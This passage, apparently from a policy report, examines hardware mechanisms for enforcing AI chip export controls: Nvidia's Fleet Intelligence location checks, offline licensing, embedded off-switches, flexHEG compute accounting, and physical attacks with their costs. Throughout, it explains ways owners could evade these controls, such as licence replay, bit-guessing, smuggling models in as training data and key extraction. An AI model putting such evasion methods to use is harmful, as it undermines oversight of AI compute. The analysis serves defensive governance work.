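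Fleet Intelligence also collects more than a location check needs. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, told AI Frontiers that a delay-based check would reveal nothing about what customers do with a chip, or even exactly where it is. But Fleet Intelligence's data on power use and workload levels could show a competitor how busy a cloud provider is. An operator that shares this data in exchange for maintenance alerts may object when sharing it becomes a condition of buying chips. According to the Nvidia guide, customers can set how long the service keeps their data, and the default is 365 days.

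### The requirement of November 2026

Jacobs objected in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the service had little value against smuggling while it was voluntary, because an operator with something to hide could decline to install it.

In November 2026, Nvidia began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol in Fleet Intelligence if they wanted to become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which cites Bloomberg. Partners receive a public endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips. Nvidia had not clarified whether existing partners would have to enrol to keep their status.

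On 30 November Nvidia went further and announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "non-US Neocloud providers", companies that specialise in renting out AI computing. They would use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. Nvidia also promised to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

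Nvidia's announcement gave neither a start date nor the method it would use to verify location during an audit, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the company had not disclosed how it would enforce the requirement or penalize a breach. Without these details, regulators would find it hard to judge whether the requirement is a security control or a reporting form.

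Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, while Megaspeed alone imported about 136,000. Nvidia's figure doesn't separate GPUs that can produce an attestation report from those that can't, or show how many diversions the tool has detected. Monitoring is voluntary, so the companies most likely to smuggle probably haven't signed up.

Buyers may still comply readily if doing so helps them obtain chips. Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a US company with a hub in Malaysia. He told Martin (2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*) that his company would adopt the tool if this helped its customers get approval. He also worried that new US rules were adding delays for honest customers who had already passed background checks.

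Even a perfect location check would not show who is renting a chip, the subject of the Commerce Department's new remote-access rules. An investigator can use location only to identify which cloud provider to ask for contracts, payment records and identity checks.

### When a chip doesn't answer

A smuggler can disconnect a chip from the landmarks and keep using it, which is simpler than faking its location, because a delay-based check does not stop the chip from computing. The check can therefore expose a diverted chip only if someone expects a response and acts when none arrives.

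This requires a list of the chips that should report, such as the registry described earlier. IAPS treats a chip that has never reported, or has stopped reporting, as one of the signs that deserve investigation. But there may be an innocent explanation, such as a failed part, a data centre that has lost its connection, or an owner who keeps spare servers switched off.

Suppose a company has 10,000 chips and on an average day 1% of them don't respond because of faults or maintenance. If it sends 100 others to China, the number not responding rises from 100 to 200. One day's results don't show which chips are missing, but a month of results might, because repaired chips start responding again and the diverted ones don't. A longer grace period therefore reduces false alarms but gives the smuggler more time. The company could also report the missing chips as broken, so the investigator would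 want to see the broken parts.

A remote location check could not distinguish a data centre that keeps its chips offline for security from one whose chips had all been removed. Offline sites would need either an exemption with regular inspections or a landmark inside the building that someone other than the owner controls.

The follow-up after the grace period matters more than the precision of the timing. An inspector could visit the site and ask the operator to produce the chips that have not responded. AI Frontiers describes the Bureau of Industry and Security as badly underfunded and warns that it may struggle to enforce the rules even with better information. Still, sending a few inspectors to sites listed as having missing chips would be a better use of their time than sending them to sites chosen at random.

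Nvidia could instead refuse to supply more chips until the missing ones responded. This threat is strongest against a cloud company that plans to keep growing and needs each new generation of GPUs. It matters little to a shell company set up for a single purchase, which will have closed before anyone notices that the chips aren't responding. Nvidia also sells mostly through server makers, so it would have to make them refuse the buyer as well. With a one-time buyer, the seller could hold back part of the order until the chips already delivered had responded from the declared site.

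Both responses come after the chips have been diverted. They may discourage future diversion, but they don't recover the hardware or stop it from running.

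## Licences, usage limits and claims about workloads

A chip that has stopped reporting can still compute, but if it needs an operating licence, it cannot run at full speed for long. A remote off-switch would be less useful in this case, because the shutdown command would never reach a disconnected chip.

In 2024 Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, proposed a scheme of this kind called offline licensing. The chip doesn't need a connection, since its owner can obtain a licence on another machine and load it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the scheme's three parts. A licence permits a certain amount of computing, a meter counts how much the chip has done, and a "throttling action" shuts the chip down or reduces its capacity when the allowance runs out. The limit could apply to the whole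 chip or to a single function, such as moving data to and from memory.

### How a chip would use a licence

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a version that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update. The licence is a small file containing the chip's device ID, a licence number, an allowance and the regulator's signature. The chip would use it as follows:

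1. Secure boot checks the firmware, which includes the licensing program and the regulator's public key.
2. The chip looks in its permanent memory for a licence with a valid signature, the chip's own device ID and a higher number than any licence it has already used.
3. It records the licence number, so that the same licence won't work again, and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. It subtracts from the meter as it works.
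5. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

The allowance is a number of clock cycles, the regular signals that time a chip's operations. Petrie's sample licence grants 10¹⁵ of them. That many cycles would last just under six days at 2 billion a second, a plausible speed for a data-centre GPU.

Each safeguard in the design blocks a different way of cheating.

| What the design needs | What an owner could do without it |
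|---|---|
| A device ID that the owner can't change | Use one licence on thousands of chips |
| Secure boot | Load firmware with no licensing program, or with the owner's key in place of the regulator's |
| Rollback protection | Reinstall an older release that needs no licence |
| A record of used licences that nobody can reset | Use one licence again and again |
| A meter that counts correctly | Work indefinitely on one allowance |

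The record of used licences may be the hardest of these to provide on existing chips. If the chip kept the record in ordinary flash memory, an owner could copy the memory before using a licence and restore the copy afterwards. A signature on the record wouldn't help, because the restored record would have a valid signature too. Fuses would prevent this, but Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. With 100 spare fuses and a working life of five years, a chip could use a new licence only about every 18 days, so a stolen chip might keep running for that long.

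A chip could avoid keeping a record by generating a random number each time it started and waiting for the regulator to sign it. This is attestation in reverse, with the chip as the verifier. An old licence would fail because it would contain the wrong number. But the chip would need a reply from the regulator every time it restarted.

The choice of meter determines what the licence can restrict. Clock cycles are easy to count and show roughly how long a chip has run, but not what kind of work it did. O'Gara and colleagues list alternatives that reveal more about the work, including arithmetic operations, energy, memory transfers and traffic between chips. Using several meters would make tampering harder, because an owner would have to falsify all of them consistently. To deter tampering, the chip would need to penalise a mismatch, perhaps by discarding the rest of the allowance, but a faulty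 sensor could then cause an honest owner to lose a licence.

Owners could also stockpile licences and keep computing after the regulator stops issuing them. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for an attestation that a chip has used its earlier licences before they grant more.

Nvidia's product brief for one version of the H100 lists code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation. Petrie infers from this that the card has most of what the design needs. He estimates that a manufacturer could build a proof of concept in three months and deploy the design within a year, compared with two to four years for a version in new hardware. These are rough guesses, because chipmakers don't publish the details needed for firmer estimates.

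Owners of chips already sold would have little reason to install the update. Petrie suggests that a government could order them to, or make it a condition of easier approval for future purchases, but neither measure would put much pressure on people who buy smuggled chips.

The security researcher Rohlf (2024) compares such schemes to digital rights management, the copy protection on films and games. He argues that the implementation would have to be nearly perfect, because the attacker holds the chip and has much more to gain than someone unlocking a phone. The most important factor is how the cost of an attack grows with the number of chips. If every chip has to be opened in a laboratory, unlocking 10,000 chips costs about 10,000 times as much as unlocking one. If they all run firmware with the same bug, the attacker pays to find the bug once and can then unlock the rest almost for free.

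### Thousands of switches on one chip

A licence check in firmware is a single point of failure. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading the check across the chip in new hardware. Each accelerator would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, and each block would control a simple but essential function, such as routing a packet of data left or right. If a block had no valid licence, its function would stop working and the chip would produce wrong results.

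Each block generates its own random number, which the owner passes to the licensing authority. The authority signs the number and returns it. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuitry and, if it is valid, raises its allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. The block holds no secret for an attacker to extract. It also doesn't rely on the chip's firmware, so altered firmware could prevent a licence from reaching the block but couldn't forge one.

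The blocks would take up little space. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie allows 40,000 for the whole block. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, so for 10,000 blocks:

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.005, or 0.5%

This is a share of the transistors, which is only a rough guide to area, and it leaves out the wiring that would carry random numbers and licences to and from the blocks. Designers would also have to place the blocks where a small delay wouldn't slow the chip.

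Redundancy helps because an attacker has to disable the blocks without damaging the functions they control. Suppose an attacker's method works on 99.9% of blocks and ruins the rest. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of disabling all 10,000 blocks without ruining any is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about one chip in 22,000. An attacker willing to use only part of the chip could disable fewer blocks, so Petrie proposes that auditors check that every path through the chip passes through several of them.

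But the outcomes aren't independent if the blocks share a flaw. A mistake in the signature circuit would appear in all 10,000 copies, and anyone who stole the authority's private key could license every block on every chip. Petrie therefore recommends putting several designs on the same chip. Some might use other signature schemes, and others might replace the random number with a counter stored in fuses. Daily licences over five years would require about 2,000 fuses.

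One variant uses no cryptography. The factory writes 10,000 random bits into a block and gives the authority a copy. At each renewal, the block requests 50 of these bits, chosen at random. After 100 renewals, an eavesdropper would have seen at most 5,000 of the bits and would typically have to guess 25 of the next 50, which leaves 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possibilities. Petrie estimates that trying them all at one guess a second would take about a year.

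That estimate holds only if the block keeps requesting the same 50 bits. If the attacker can get a new request for each guess, perhaps by restarting the chip, the attack is much faster. The attacker already knows half the bits and guesses half of the others correctly, so each bit has a three-quarters chance of being right. All 50 are right about once in 1.8 million tries, which takes three weeks at one guess a second. The block would need to request more bits or limit the number of attempts.

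If a million chips each had 10,000 blocks and every block needed two licences a day, the authority would have to sign 20 billion licences a day, or about 230,000 a second. Even at that rate, a 128-bit random number would be extremely unlikely to repeat within five years, so an owner couldn't expect to reuse an old licence.

### Limiting which chips can work together

A licence restricts all of a chip's work, including work that no regulator objects to. RAND's "fixed set" design is narrower. The supplier groups chips into pods, and each chip can exchange data at high speed with others in its pod but only much more slowly with anything outside it. Customers could still run smaller jobs inside a pod, but they couldn't easily join many pods into a cluster for training a frontier model.

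Each chip needs a device identity to prove to neighbouring chips that it belongs to the pod, and secure boot to protect the firmware that checks this. Encryption can enforce a limit on the pod's size if each chip shares its keys only with approved chips, because any other chip plugged into the pod will receive data it can't read. Blackwell's encrypted NVLink connections show that chipmakers can encrypt fast links, though Nvidia uses the encryption to protect customers' data rather than to limit cluster size.

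Chips in large clusters fail regularly, and a fixed list complicates repairs because a replacement wouldn't be on its neighbours' lists. O'Gara and colleagues treat secure replacement as an open question. They also describe an adjustable cap on the number of partners a chip could have, without specifying which ones. A regulator could raise the cap for an approved customer, but so could an attacker who learned to forge the regulator's instruction.

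Training methods that need less communication weaken both designs. In one common arrangement, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model on different data, and the groups regularly average their changes. Suppose two pods are training a model whose changes take up 200 gigabytes, over a link that carries 1 gigabyte a second, so each exchange takes 200 seconds. If the pods exchange changes after every 10-second training step, they spend 95% of their time waiting, but exchanging only once every 500 steps cuts that to about 4%.

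This kind of training may be less efficient because the copies drift apart between exchanges, and each pod must be large enough to train a whole copy. But the regulator couldn't easily prevent this training by slowing the link. To make the pods wait 95% of the time again, it would have to cut the link to 2 megabytes a second, which is slower than many home internet connections, and ordinary customers need the same link to load their data.

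An attacker might also need to tamper with only a few chips. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a small number of compromised devices could carry the averaged changes from one pod to another while the rest of the chips stayed within the limit. A licence works better here, because each chip uses up its own allowance wherever the chips it works with are located.

### A processor that checks the work

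Neither a licence nor a pod can show what a developer trained. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) are a proposal to add that ability. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) required that nobody be able to bypass the check without permanently disabling the chip, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. In *Interim Report*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) developed the idea with international agreements in mind. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) then commissioned a longer study, in which Petrie and colleagues (2025) accept that early versions may have weaker security and simpler rules.

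The design puts an accelerator and a small "guarantee processor" inside a protective enclosure. The guarantee processor reads the data and instructions passing in and out of the accelerator, checks them against a rule, and signs the result. It doesn't need to send the data to anyone, so a developer could prove a fact about a model without revealing how the model works. Rival states that wouldn't trust an inspector with their secrets could use these signed results instead.

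The owner could use the processor only to make claims, and choose whether to show anyone the certificates. Or the processor could enforce a rule by blocking work that breaks it. A rule might require a licence only for training runs above a certain size, or allow a finished model to run only on approved devices. Petrie and colleagues would let the parties to an agreement decide who can set and change the rules.

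In the strongest version, everything that enters or leaves the accelerator has to pass through the guarantee processor's part of the circuit, which Petrie and Aarne call an interlock. The accelerator can't bypass the interlock, so a verifier has less need to trust it. But the interlock has to keep up with the traffic. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its memory, 900 with other GPUs over NVLink and 128 over its connection to the host and the wider network.

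The network card is the easiest place to put an interlock because it handles the slowest traffic and data-centre operators can already replace it. The card has access to traffic between servers, but not to the data that GPUs in the same server exchange over NVLink. It might be able to read the GPUs' memory directly, though Nvidia's confidential-computing mode currently blocks outside devices from doing this.

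### Following a claim about training compute

Some rules depend on the number of operations in a training run. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer could understate its total by declaring that most of a data centre was serving customers when all of it was training one model, or by describing successive stages of one long run as separate projects.

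Petrie and Aarne explain how flexHEG could produce a better count. Every accelerator restarts to clear its memory, and its interlock starts a log with a new session name and a count of zero. The interlock adds the accelerator's operations to the count as they happen. Whenever the accelerator sends data to another, the interlock attaches the log. The receiving interlock copies any new entries into its own log. If both logs list the same accelerator, it keeps the higher count. When the finished model leaves the cluster, an interlock adds up the entries and signs a certificate stating the total.

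The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each kept only a running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 to get 5,000. With separate entries, A's log lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000.

A log for a million accelerators would be about 30 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne consider this insignificant beside the gigabytes that accelerators exchange. It would add a lot to smaller messages, though, so a working version would probably send only the entries that had changed.

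The method assumes that the interlock can count the operations inside its own accelerator, which is difficult. The accelerator's built-in counters are convenient, but the interlock is partly meant to avoid the need to trust the accelerator. Power readings are harder to falsify without physical changes, but they give only an approximate count. The interlock could also calculate the count from the programs sent to the accelerator, but this would be accurate only if the accelerator runs them as written.

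For more assurance, the guarantee processor could repeat some of the calculations. Petrie and Aarne suggest that it should be powerful enough to check the work of one of the 192 main computing units on a Blackwell chip. If it rechecked a random 1 in 192 of the declared calculations and a developer had falsified 1,000, it would have about a 0.5% chance of missing all of them. This would catch false results but not extra calculations that the developer never declared. Detecting those would require another measurement, such as power use.

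Data from outside the cluster is a harder problem, because better meters can't solve it. A developer could train a model up to the limit, save it, restart the cluster and load the model again as "training data". The new log would not count the earlier training. The interlock can record a hash of everything that comes in, but a hash doesn't reveal whether a file contains books or a partly trained model.

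Petrie and Aarne offer two remedies. An auditor could inspect incoming data and sign its hash, which would mean checking enormous datasets, perhaps by sampling. Or the interlock could accept data only if someone had registered its hash at least three months earlier. If each run could use 10²⁶ operations, a developer would need ten runs to reach 10²⁷, and the nine waits between them would total more than two years. Honest developers would also have to wait to use new data. The interlock could admit small amounts of data, such as users' questions, without delay, but it would have to keep a running total so that nobody could bring in a model piece by piece.

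A claim about how much compute a training run used is one of the simpler ones to verify. To show how a developer trained a model, though, the system might have to record every calculation and how it fed into the next. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each accelerator would produce about 10 kilobytes of such records a second, so a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would produce a gigabyte a second. A claim that a model is safe would also need a reliable test of safety, which doesn't exist yet.

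### Prototypes and funding

Development of flexHEG is at an early stage. The working prototype that Petrie and Aarne describe takes detailed measurements of an accelerator's power use. These may help to distinguish kinds of work, but the prototype is far from an interlock that handles all of the accelerator's traffic. Petrie and Aarne aimed for large-scale deployment by 2027. They estimated that adding new hardware to the leading accelerator designs could alone take one to four years, so only parts that operators could fit to existing machines had much chance of meeting the target.

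Software can give more direct evidence of how a chip is used. In 2025 the companies EQTY Lab and Mithril Security were developing ways to keep a signed record of the programs and data in a training run, using the trusted execution environment in the host's processor. An auditor could compare the record with the developer's account. However, the developer could still do other training without the software, and an owner with physical access might be able to falsify the record.

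ARIA's commission shows some public-sector interest in Britain. In the United States, CNAS (2024) urged the government to fund research on hardware-enabled mechanisms, both directly and through partnerships with industry. It named the defence research agency DARPA and the standards institute NIST among the possible funders.

### Limits that companies already sell

Companies restrict hardware for their own reasons. Intel On Demand, for example, requires customers to buy a licence to use certain functions already built into their processors, which shows that a large chipmaker can sell locked hardware and unlock it later. But the processor works without these paid extras, whereas a chip without a regulator's licence could be disabled entirely.

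Nvidia has also artificially limited the AI performance of some consumer GPUs, according to IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*. It did so to steer businesses towards its more expensive data-centre products.

In 2021 Nvidia limited the speed at which some gaming GPUs could mine cryptocurrency, hoping to leave more of them for gamers. It then accidentally released a test driver that lifted the limit. Better signature checks would not have prevented this, because the driver came from Nvidia. Under a licensing scheme, a similar mistake in signed firmware could unlock every chip on which it was installed.

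The mining limit also had to detect a particular kind of workload. Petrie expects offline licensing to be simpler to build because the chip only has to count cycles.

### When an honest owner can't get a licence

A licensing scheme can also disable chips that nobody has misused. Petrie considers two ways this could happen. If someone destroyed every copy of the authority's private key, chips would stop permanently as their licences ran out. If the network between the owner and the authority failed, chips would stop when they had used up their current allowance. Petrie also considers theft of the key, which would make the restriction worthless.

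His replies are sensible, but reducing one risk can increase another. Backup keys in several countries protect against loss but give a thief more places to attack. Requiring several parties to approve each licence makes theft harder, but an absent or unwilling party can hold up renewals. Separate keys for different batches of chips limit the damage from either failure, but give the authority more keys to protect.

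To cope with network failures, Petrie recommends licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a fallback. With 64-byte signatures and 10,000 blocks per chip, one round of licences for 100,000 chips comes to 64 gigabytes, which a courier could carry on a small portable drive. But a longer licence gives a thief more time to use a stolen chip, and delays a regulator who wants to halt dangerous training.

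A power cut would be worse than a network failure because, in both of Petrie's designs, a chip loses its unused allowance when it shuts down. With embedded off-switches, a data centre that lost power would restart with every block's allowance at zero, however recently its owner had renewed the licences, and a storm that cut the power might well have cut the network too. The firmware design could restart from a spare licence if the chip stored several, but a thief could use the stored licences in the same way.

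The damage would also depend on what a chip could do without a licence. If it slowed down instead of stopping, its owner could keep essential services running, but a smuggler with enough chips could tolerate the lower speed. Petrie and colleagues consider guaranteeing that some workloads could never be blocked by a later rule. The chip would then have to recognise those workloads reliably, and a developer would have a strong incentive to disguise a forbidden training run as one of them.

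## The security assumptions, and an owner with physical access

Attestation, location checks and operating licences all ask someone to trust a chip that is out of sight. A regulator receives a signed report and concludes that a particular chip is running approved firmware, perhaps in a declared place. That conclusion is safe only if seven premises hold:

1. The chip's secret never left the chip, so nothing else can sign with its key.
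2. The manufacturer certified only genuine chips.
3. The boot code is sound and runs as written, so the chip blocks unapproved firmware and measures the rest correctly.
4. The signer is honest: whoever holds the firmware-signing key approves only firmware that follows the rule, and nobody else has the key.
5. The verifier's expected values are right.
6. The report comes from the machine in question.
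7. A missing answer has consequences.

The last premise is about enforcement rather than technology, but without it an owner can avoid the whole argument by unplugging a cable.

If the seven premises were independent and each had a 95% chance of holding, all seven would hold only about 70% of the time. But they aren't independent. Someone who has copied a chip's secret can sign a report of any firmware, even if the boot code is sound and the expected values are right.

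Earlier sections explained how a factory can certify a fake chip, how faulty boot code or a stolen signing key can let altered firmware run, and how a verifier can hold the wrong values or receive another machine's report. This section looks more closely at the assumption about the chip's secret, because that assumption depends heavily on who has physical possession of the chip.

### Whether the secret is still only in the chip

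A secret can leak during manufacture, while the chip is running, or when someone takes apart a chip that is switched off. To prevent leaks during manufacture, O'Gara and colleagues recommend that the chip generate its own keys, so that there is no outside copy to delete.

Encrypted fuses or a physical unclonable function (PUF) can protect a chip's secret while the chip is switched off. But a running chip needs the secret in usable form to sign anything. Petrie and Aarne point out that the secret then passes through wires and registers, where an attacker with laboratory equipment might read it. One defence is to arrange the circuits so that nobody can reach those wires without first destroying the PUF.

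Another defence is to keep the key in a small cryptographic module with few connections to the rest of the chip. O'Gara and colleagues favour such modules because they are simple enough to check thoroughly. But the module signs whatever it receives, so if another part of the chip sends it a false measurement, that measurement will carry a valid signature.

The damage from a leak depends on which secret is exposed. A stolen DICE signing key is useless once verifiers stop accepting the firmware version it belongs to. But a thief with the device secret can compute the key for every version, including future ones, so the only remedy is to stop trusting that chip's identity.

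No remote test can show that a chip's secret has not leaked. A copy of the secret produces the same signatures as the original, so a chip whose secret leaked last year will pass every check it passed before. The evidence is therefore indirect. A verifier might notice the same identity in two places, or an inspector might find a broken seal. A laboratory can also try to extract keys from sample chips and publish how long this took. That is the most useful evidence because it gives some idea of how hard an attack is, but it covers only the methods the laboratory tried.

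### When the owner is the adversary

Most commercial chip security protects the owner of a device or data from an outsider, such as a thief, a malware author or another customer of the same cloud provider. The owner wants this protection, installs patches and reports anything strange. Copy protection is the best-known exception. O'Gara and colleagues emphasise that, with rules on AI chips, the users themselves may be the attackers.

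An owner has several advantages over a thief. Someone who steals one phone has one phone to experiment on, and the victim may soon disable it. A company that buys 10,000 accelerators can ruin 50 of them while learning how they work and lose only 0.5% of its stock. It can keep trying in its own laboratory or a hired one for as long as the chips are worth using, and nobody outside sees the failures.

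Owners also differ in how much they mind being caught. O'Gara and colleagues use three settings from CNAS. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very anxious to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial one, they spend heavily but still want to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial one, they spend heavily and don't care whether they are discovered.

Petrie and Aarne class a company under domestic regulation as a covert attacker. Such a company could involve only a few trusted employees, since any of them might become a whistleblower. Their example is Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped rig cars to pass emissions tests. A state that was secretly breaking a treaty might employ hundreds of specialists, and one that had openly abandoned the treaty could employ thousands.

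A buyer of smuggled chips fits the open category, at least in a country that won't admit American inspectors. That buyer can cut a chip open right away without worrying about leaving signs of tampering. Many export-control proposals target this buyer, whose attacks are also the hardest for hardware to resist.

### Firms, non-state groups and states

Ansari sorts attackers by what they are able to do, and argues that calling hardware simply "tamper-proof" hides the differences between them.

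The first tier is firms that want to avoid licence costs or reporting duties. Ansari expects them to look mostly for logical weaknesses, such as badly enforced secure boot or a bug in the licence-checking code. Signed firmware and a sound root of trust can, in principle, deal with these weaknesses, and high-end accelerators such as the H100 already have some form of both. However, Ansari quotes Kulp and colleagues at RAND, who warn that the existing features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

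The second tier consists of well-resourced non-state groups in permissive countries. They could physically attack chips with commercially available equipment, but only selected chips. Ansari doubts that the tiny security blocks in Petrie's embedded off-switch design could withstand such attacks. Experience with smart cards and payment terminals suggests that good defences take up space, power and design effort. Space may be the smallest of these problems, because even if the defences doubled the size of every block, 10,000 blocks would use only about 1% of an H100's transistors. But designers would have to make the defences work in a very small circuit, and any weakness in that circuit would be repeated across the chip.

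The third tier is states with specialised semiconductor laboratories, which can alter individual circuits or reverse-engineer a whole chip. Ansari thinks it is economically implausible even for a state to do this to thousands of chips one at a time, and worries more about the supply chain. A state that inserted a backdoor during design or manufacturing could compromise an entire production run. Petrie and Aarne add that a state might help design the hardware that checks its own compliance with a treaty, and so could plant a subtle weakness in it.

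The tiers are a useful guide, but a buyer can move between them. A firm can hire a laboratory, and a company whose government wants it to succeed may get help from the state. The tools are also becoming cheaper, and O'Gara and colleagues give as examples electron microscopes and the ion-beam machines that can modify a finished chip. They also see newer chips as harder to attack in one respect, because smaller features and more layers make a particular circuit harder to find. The same complexity makes it harder for defenders to find a hidden backdoor.

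### Physical attacks and the premises they break

Physical attacks fall into four broad classes. Each threatens a different part of the argument for trusting an attestation report, so no single defence is enough.

| Class of attack | What the attacker does | Premise at risk | Main defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side channels | Infers a secret from a chip's timing, power use or emissions | The secret never left the chip | Circuits whose timing and power use reveal little about the secret; added randomness |
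| Induced faults | Disturbs the chip so that it makes a mistake during a check | The boot code runs as written | Repeating important checks; sensors that detect the disturbance |
| Probing | Reads or alters circuits inside the chip | The secret never left the chip; the boot code runs as written | Protective meshes and enclosures; no readable secret while the power is off |
| Bus interception | Reads or alters data passing between components | The secret never left the chip; the report comes from the machine in question | Keeping keys on one chip; encrypting and authenticating traffic; enclosing the components together |

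Boot code with no bugs can still give the wrong result if someone disturbs the circuit that runs it. A review of the source code, or even a mathematical proof that the code is correct, therefore supports the premise about boot code only while the hardware behaves normally.

The classes also differ in the traces they leave. Probing usually damages a chip's packaging, which an inspector might notice. A side-channel attack may leave the chip unmarked, so a seal on the chip would not reveal the attack, but a seal on the server might.

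SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology disclosed an attack called TEE.fail in October 2025. The attack lets someone with physical access to a server extract keys from the trusted execution environments of current Intel and AMD processors, and so undermine the Nvidia GPU attestation that relies on them.

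In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD acknowledged the result but said it does not plan to provide mitigations, because physical attacks are out of scope for the technology concerned. Intel had said after two similar attacks on older machines that they fell outside the protection its memory encryption offers, and it kept to that position in its *TEE.fail* (2025). Petrie and Aarne noted in April 2025 that Nvidia did not claim its confidential computing could resist sophisticated physical tampering either.

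Excluding physical attacks is defensible for companies selling to cloud customers. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* describes trusted execution environments as meant to protect data even from attackers with full control of a system's software. Locked doors and guards are supposed to keep attackers away from the hardware, but an attacker who owns the building controls both. A regulator who relies on these products to constrain the hardware's owner is therefore using them in a situation their makers have explicitly excluded.

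TEE.fail matters most for rules that rely on the CPU's report, for example to verify which software ran on a server. A rule that needs only the GPU's own signature is less exposed, because the extracted keys came from the CPU's side. The paper doesn't show how hard it would be to extract the secret in a GPU's fuses.

### What an attack costs per chip

No chip can resist unlimited effort, so a regulator needs to know whether an attack is worth the trouble. Suppose an attacker spends a fixed amount F on working out the attack, then m on each chip. If freeing one chip from the rule is worth v, an attack on N chips pays when:

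N(v − m) > F

The fixed cost covers research, equipment and ruined samples. The cost per chip covers laboratory time and labour. If m is greater than v, the attacker loses money on every chip, so attacking more chips increases the loss.

The figures in this table are invented to show how the formula works. Freeing a chip is worth $20,000 in every case, and the attacker has 10,000 chips.

| Illustrative case | Fixed cost F | Cost per chip m | Chips needed to break even | Result for 10,000 chips |
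|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique keys, moderate laboratory work | $5 million | $15,000 | 1,000 | Gain of $45 million |
| Unique keys, difficult laboratory work | $5 million | $25,000 | No number is enough | Loss of $55 million |
| One secret shared by all chips | $5 million | $10 | About 250 | Gain of about $195 million |
| Shared secret, ten times harder to obtain | $50 million | $10 | About 2,500 | Gain of about $150 million |

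If each chip has a unique key, raising the cost of the laboratory work from $15,000 to $25,000 per chip turns the attacker's large gain into a large loss. If the chips share a secret, making it ten times as expensive to obtain adds $45 million to the attacker's costs, but the attack is still very profitable.

A shared secret is also dangerous because the attacker can sell or publish it, and other owners can then use it at almost no cost. A leak is harder to contain too, because the verifier must either accept forgeries or reject every honest owner, whereas it can reject a single chip if that chip's unique key leaks.

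Unique device keys don't remove every shared weakness. A flaw in the boot code, a stolen signing key or a backdoor planted at the factory can still let an attacker compromise many chips at a very low cost per chip.

Failed attempts can make an attack unprofitable. In the first case, if only 80% of attempts succeed and the rest destroy a chip that costs $30,000 to replace, the average gain before costs falls to $16,000 per attempt. The laboratory work costs $15,000 and the ruined chips add an average of $6,000, so the attacker loses an average of $5,000 per attempt. A defence that sometimes destroys the chip can therefore be worthwhile even if it usually fails.

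Time can limit an attacker more than money does. If each chip needs two days on a specialised machine and the attacker has ten machines, 10,000 chips will take about five and a half years. By then, the chips may be too old for frontier work.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest making chips to several different designs, so that each attack works on only some of them. If the 10,000 chips in the first case were split evenly among ten designs, an attacker who spent $5 million on breaking one design would free 1,000 chips and only break even. This works only if each design requires a new attack, and much of the equipment and knowledge from the first attack would probably carry over to the second.

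The formula also shows that a high cost per chip gives little protection when an attacker needs to compromise only a few chips. Petrie and Aarne observe that stealing a valuable model may require breaking into only one device. In that case N is 1, v could be billions of dollars, and an attacker would pay millions to break into a single chip. Limits on cluster size have a similar weakness because a few compromised chips could defeat them, but licensing doesn't.

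Nobody has published a reliable figure for m on a current accelerator. Ansari's judgement that attacks on individual chips don't scale is plausible, but no cost measurements support it. Petrie and Aarne believe that states could probably defeat the best enclosures available today and say that the cost per device is hard to estimate. The value of v is also uncertain. A company might compare it with the price of renting a legal chip, whereas a government that believed it was in an AI race might pay far more.

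### Tamper-proof, tamper-evident and tamper-responsive

O'Gara and colleagues define tamper-proof hardware as hardware that no relevant attacker has the ability or the budget to tamper with. This definition depends on the attacker, so the same chip could be tamper-proof against a firm but not against a state. They use the weaker term "tamper-resistant" for hardware that is too expensive for some attackers to tamper with, but not for all.

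Tamper-evident hardware lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that an attack has happened, but it doesn't stop the attack. Tamper-responsive hardware detects an attack in progress and reacts, for instance by deleting its keys or disabling the chip.

Whether tamper evidence is enough depends on what the rule has to achieve. Petrie and Aarne consider it sufficient for checking what an owner has already done, as long as nobody could tamper with many devices unnoticed. It isn't sufficient for enforcing a promise about future use. If an owner breaks the rule openly, evidence of tampering reveals nothing new, and the chips keep running without the restriction. To hold that owner to the promise, the hardware has to disable itself before the owner can remove the restriction.

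The flexHEG enclosure can therefore include sensors that trigger such a response. A conductive mesh in the walls could detect a breach, because cutting or piercing it changes its electrical properties. Another method fills the enclosure with radio waves and detects changes in how they reflect, though Petrie and Aarne note that tests of one prototype had used only metallic probes. Other sensors could detect unusual light, temperature or voltage.

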